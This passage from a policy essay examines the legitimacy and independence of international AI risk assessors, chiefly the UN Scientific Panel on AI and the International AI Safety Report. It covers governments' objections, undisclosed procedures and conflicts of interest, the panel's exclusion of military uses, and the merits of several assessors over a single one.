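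Some of these objections are unconvincing, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and China and Russia have only three of its 40 members between them. The complaint about how members were selected is stronger. More than 2,600 people applied, and Guterres said that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed the candidates. A government that already distrusted the UN would have little reason to trust its choice.

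Ukraine supported the Panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said the expert's close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding support from the other 39.

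Britain voted for the list, but its delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make these procedures public. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran similarly asked the Panel to listen to developing countries.

These governments wanted different things from a legitimate assessor, and some would be much easier to satisfy than others. The Panel could meet Britain's request by publishing a document. It could partly address Ukraine's concern by keeping members out of discussions where they have a conflict of interest. Meeting China's request would leave the Panel's 40 part-time experts less time for frontier risks, because they would have to write more about capacity-building. No change in procedure would satisfy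 the United States if its real objection is to the UN dealing with AI at all.

Nothing since then suggests that Washington has changed its mind. It sent only a working-level official to the Global Dialogue in July, and Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September was at least as hostile to global control of AI. Washington prefers to talk to Beijing directly. The Panel still has American expertise, because two American scientists sit on it despite their government's vote.

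### What the Panel has not published

The Panel has only partly answered the British request. At the June briefing, Bengio explained that members had worried one of them might hold up the whole report. They therefore agreed that each member could sign off on the final draft or record a disagreement at the end, but that nobody could veto the majority view. Maria Ressa listed safeguards against interference, including continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality, and strict limits on who could enter meetings or see documents.

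Confidentiality makes it harder for a government or company to pressure a member, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone did. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the report does not explain how the Panel decided what to include when its members disagreed. The report names the donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they set, and it contains no declarations of interest by individual members. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so this criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

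Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of improper influence. They want the Panel to publish its methods, show competing views where experts disagree, and set up a committee to manage conflicts of interest. They note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews them in confidence. A searchable database would probably do more to reassure a rival government, because that government would not have to trust a committee's review.

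The Panel does not appear to have published its procedures. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out its principles and procedures in February 2024, about three months before the interim report. That order is better because a government is more likely to accept rules when it does not yet know whose models the findings will criticise. If the Panel publishes its rules only after a dispute, the losing side will suspect that the Panel wrote them to fit the result.

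### Who backed the AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, lists advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India, Britain, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States, which had an adviser for the first edition in January 2025. The second edition gives no reason for the country's absence.

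Nominating an adviser is a weak form of backing. The advisers gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the text, and the report does not claim to represent any government's views. China can nominate an adviser and still reject a finding, much as the four governments did with the IPCC's report in 2018. Its rejection would be easier to defend than theirs, because it never approved the text.

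Although the US government did not support the report, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon helped to write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among its reviewers. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers. Experts from the United States and China can evidently work on the same text, even when only one of their governments supports it.

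The report's British connection could be a problem in a dispute. Nine of the 14 people in its secretariat come from the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five come from Mila, a research institute that Bengio founded in Montreal. The secretariat supports the writers and does not decide the content. But if the report found a Chinese model unusually dangerous, Beijing could point out that staff of a Western government's security institute had helped produce it.

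### Leaving out the military

The resolution that created the UN Panel restricts it to the "non-military domain". This probably made it easier for states to agree. No government had to worry that the Panel would ask about its weapons, and armed forces had less reason to oppose the resolution.

The same model can have both civilian and military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reads its mandate as excluding even the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. The panel can study whether AI helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, but it would have to leave out a state weapons laboratory using the same model for the same purpose. It can also discuss criminals who use AI to break into a power grid, but not an army that plans to do so in a war.

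Rival states fear these excluded uses most and also stand to gain most from them. As in the earlier two-state example, a state with more to lose from a restriction wants an agreement only when the chance of danger is higher, and a military advantage adds to what it would lose. The Panel may help the two states agree on the chance of danger, but it cannot tell them what the military advantage is worth.

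Extending the Panel's mandate to military uses might not have helped much. Armed forces would have kept their best evidence secret, and few governments would share it with a panel that included their rivals' scientists. The Panel can still assess what AI models can do without discussing who would use them. A finding that models can take over a well-defended network is about as useful to a general as to a bank, and it falls within the Panel's mandate as long as the Panel discusses only the civilian implications.

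### One assessor or several

The main argument for a single assessor is that it gives negotiators one text to work from. If three bodies publish different estimates, each government can cite the one that suits it. Bommasani thinks parallel efforts usually do no harm in research, but may fragment the consensus scientists are trying to form. He wants NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to organise the work of building that consensus for AI. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so it could involve far more scientists than a panel of 40. But he acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding and that some researchers have trouble getting visas. Rival governments would probably object to both.

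Several assessors can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose an assessor reaches the wrong conclusion 10% of the time. If three such assessors make unrelated mistakes, the majority will be wrong only about 3% of the time. But suppose misleading data from AI companies lead all three to the wrong conclusion in 6% of cases, and the assessors' other mistakes are unrelated. Each assessor is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 6.5% of the time, so the extra assessors help much less.

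The two existing assessments of AI, the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's, share people and evidence. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the Panel and were senior advisers to the Report. The Panel cites the Report as evidence, and both rely heavily on tests by developers and a few research groups. When the two assessments agree, a sceptical government may reasonably count this as little more than one opinion.

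Choosing assessors for their independence from each other can also go wrong, because a second opinion adds little if whoever picks the experts can predict their answer. In 1976 the CIA let a team of outside experts, most already known for hawkish views, reassess its evidence on Soviet forces. The team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that.

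The most promising arrangement for the United States and China may be for each to choose its own team of assessors and for both teams to answer the same questions. The teams would agree on the questions and the standard of evidence beforehand, then publish a joint list of their points of agreement and disagreement. A finding would be most persuasive if it went against the interests of the country whose team reported it, for example if Chinese scientists identified a danger in a Chinese model. Neither government could veto the other team's findings, though either could still stop its own team from publishing.

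Other countries would still need the UN Panel, because they would have no team in such an exercise. The Panel could compare the two teams' published answers, at least on civilian questions, and explain the differences to everyone else. But states would be unwise to depend on it alone. It relies on voluntary funding, and the UN General Assembly may reconsider its mandate in a review during the session that begins in September 2027. The Panel's first members will then be just over halfway through their term.
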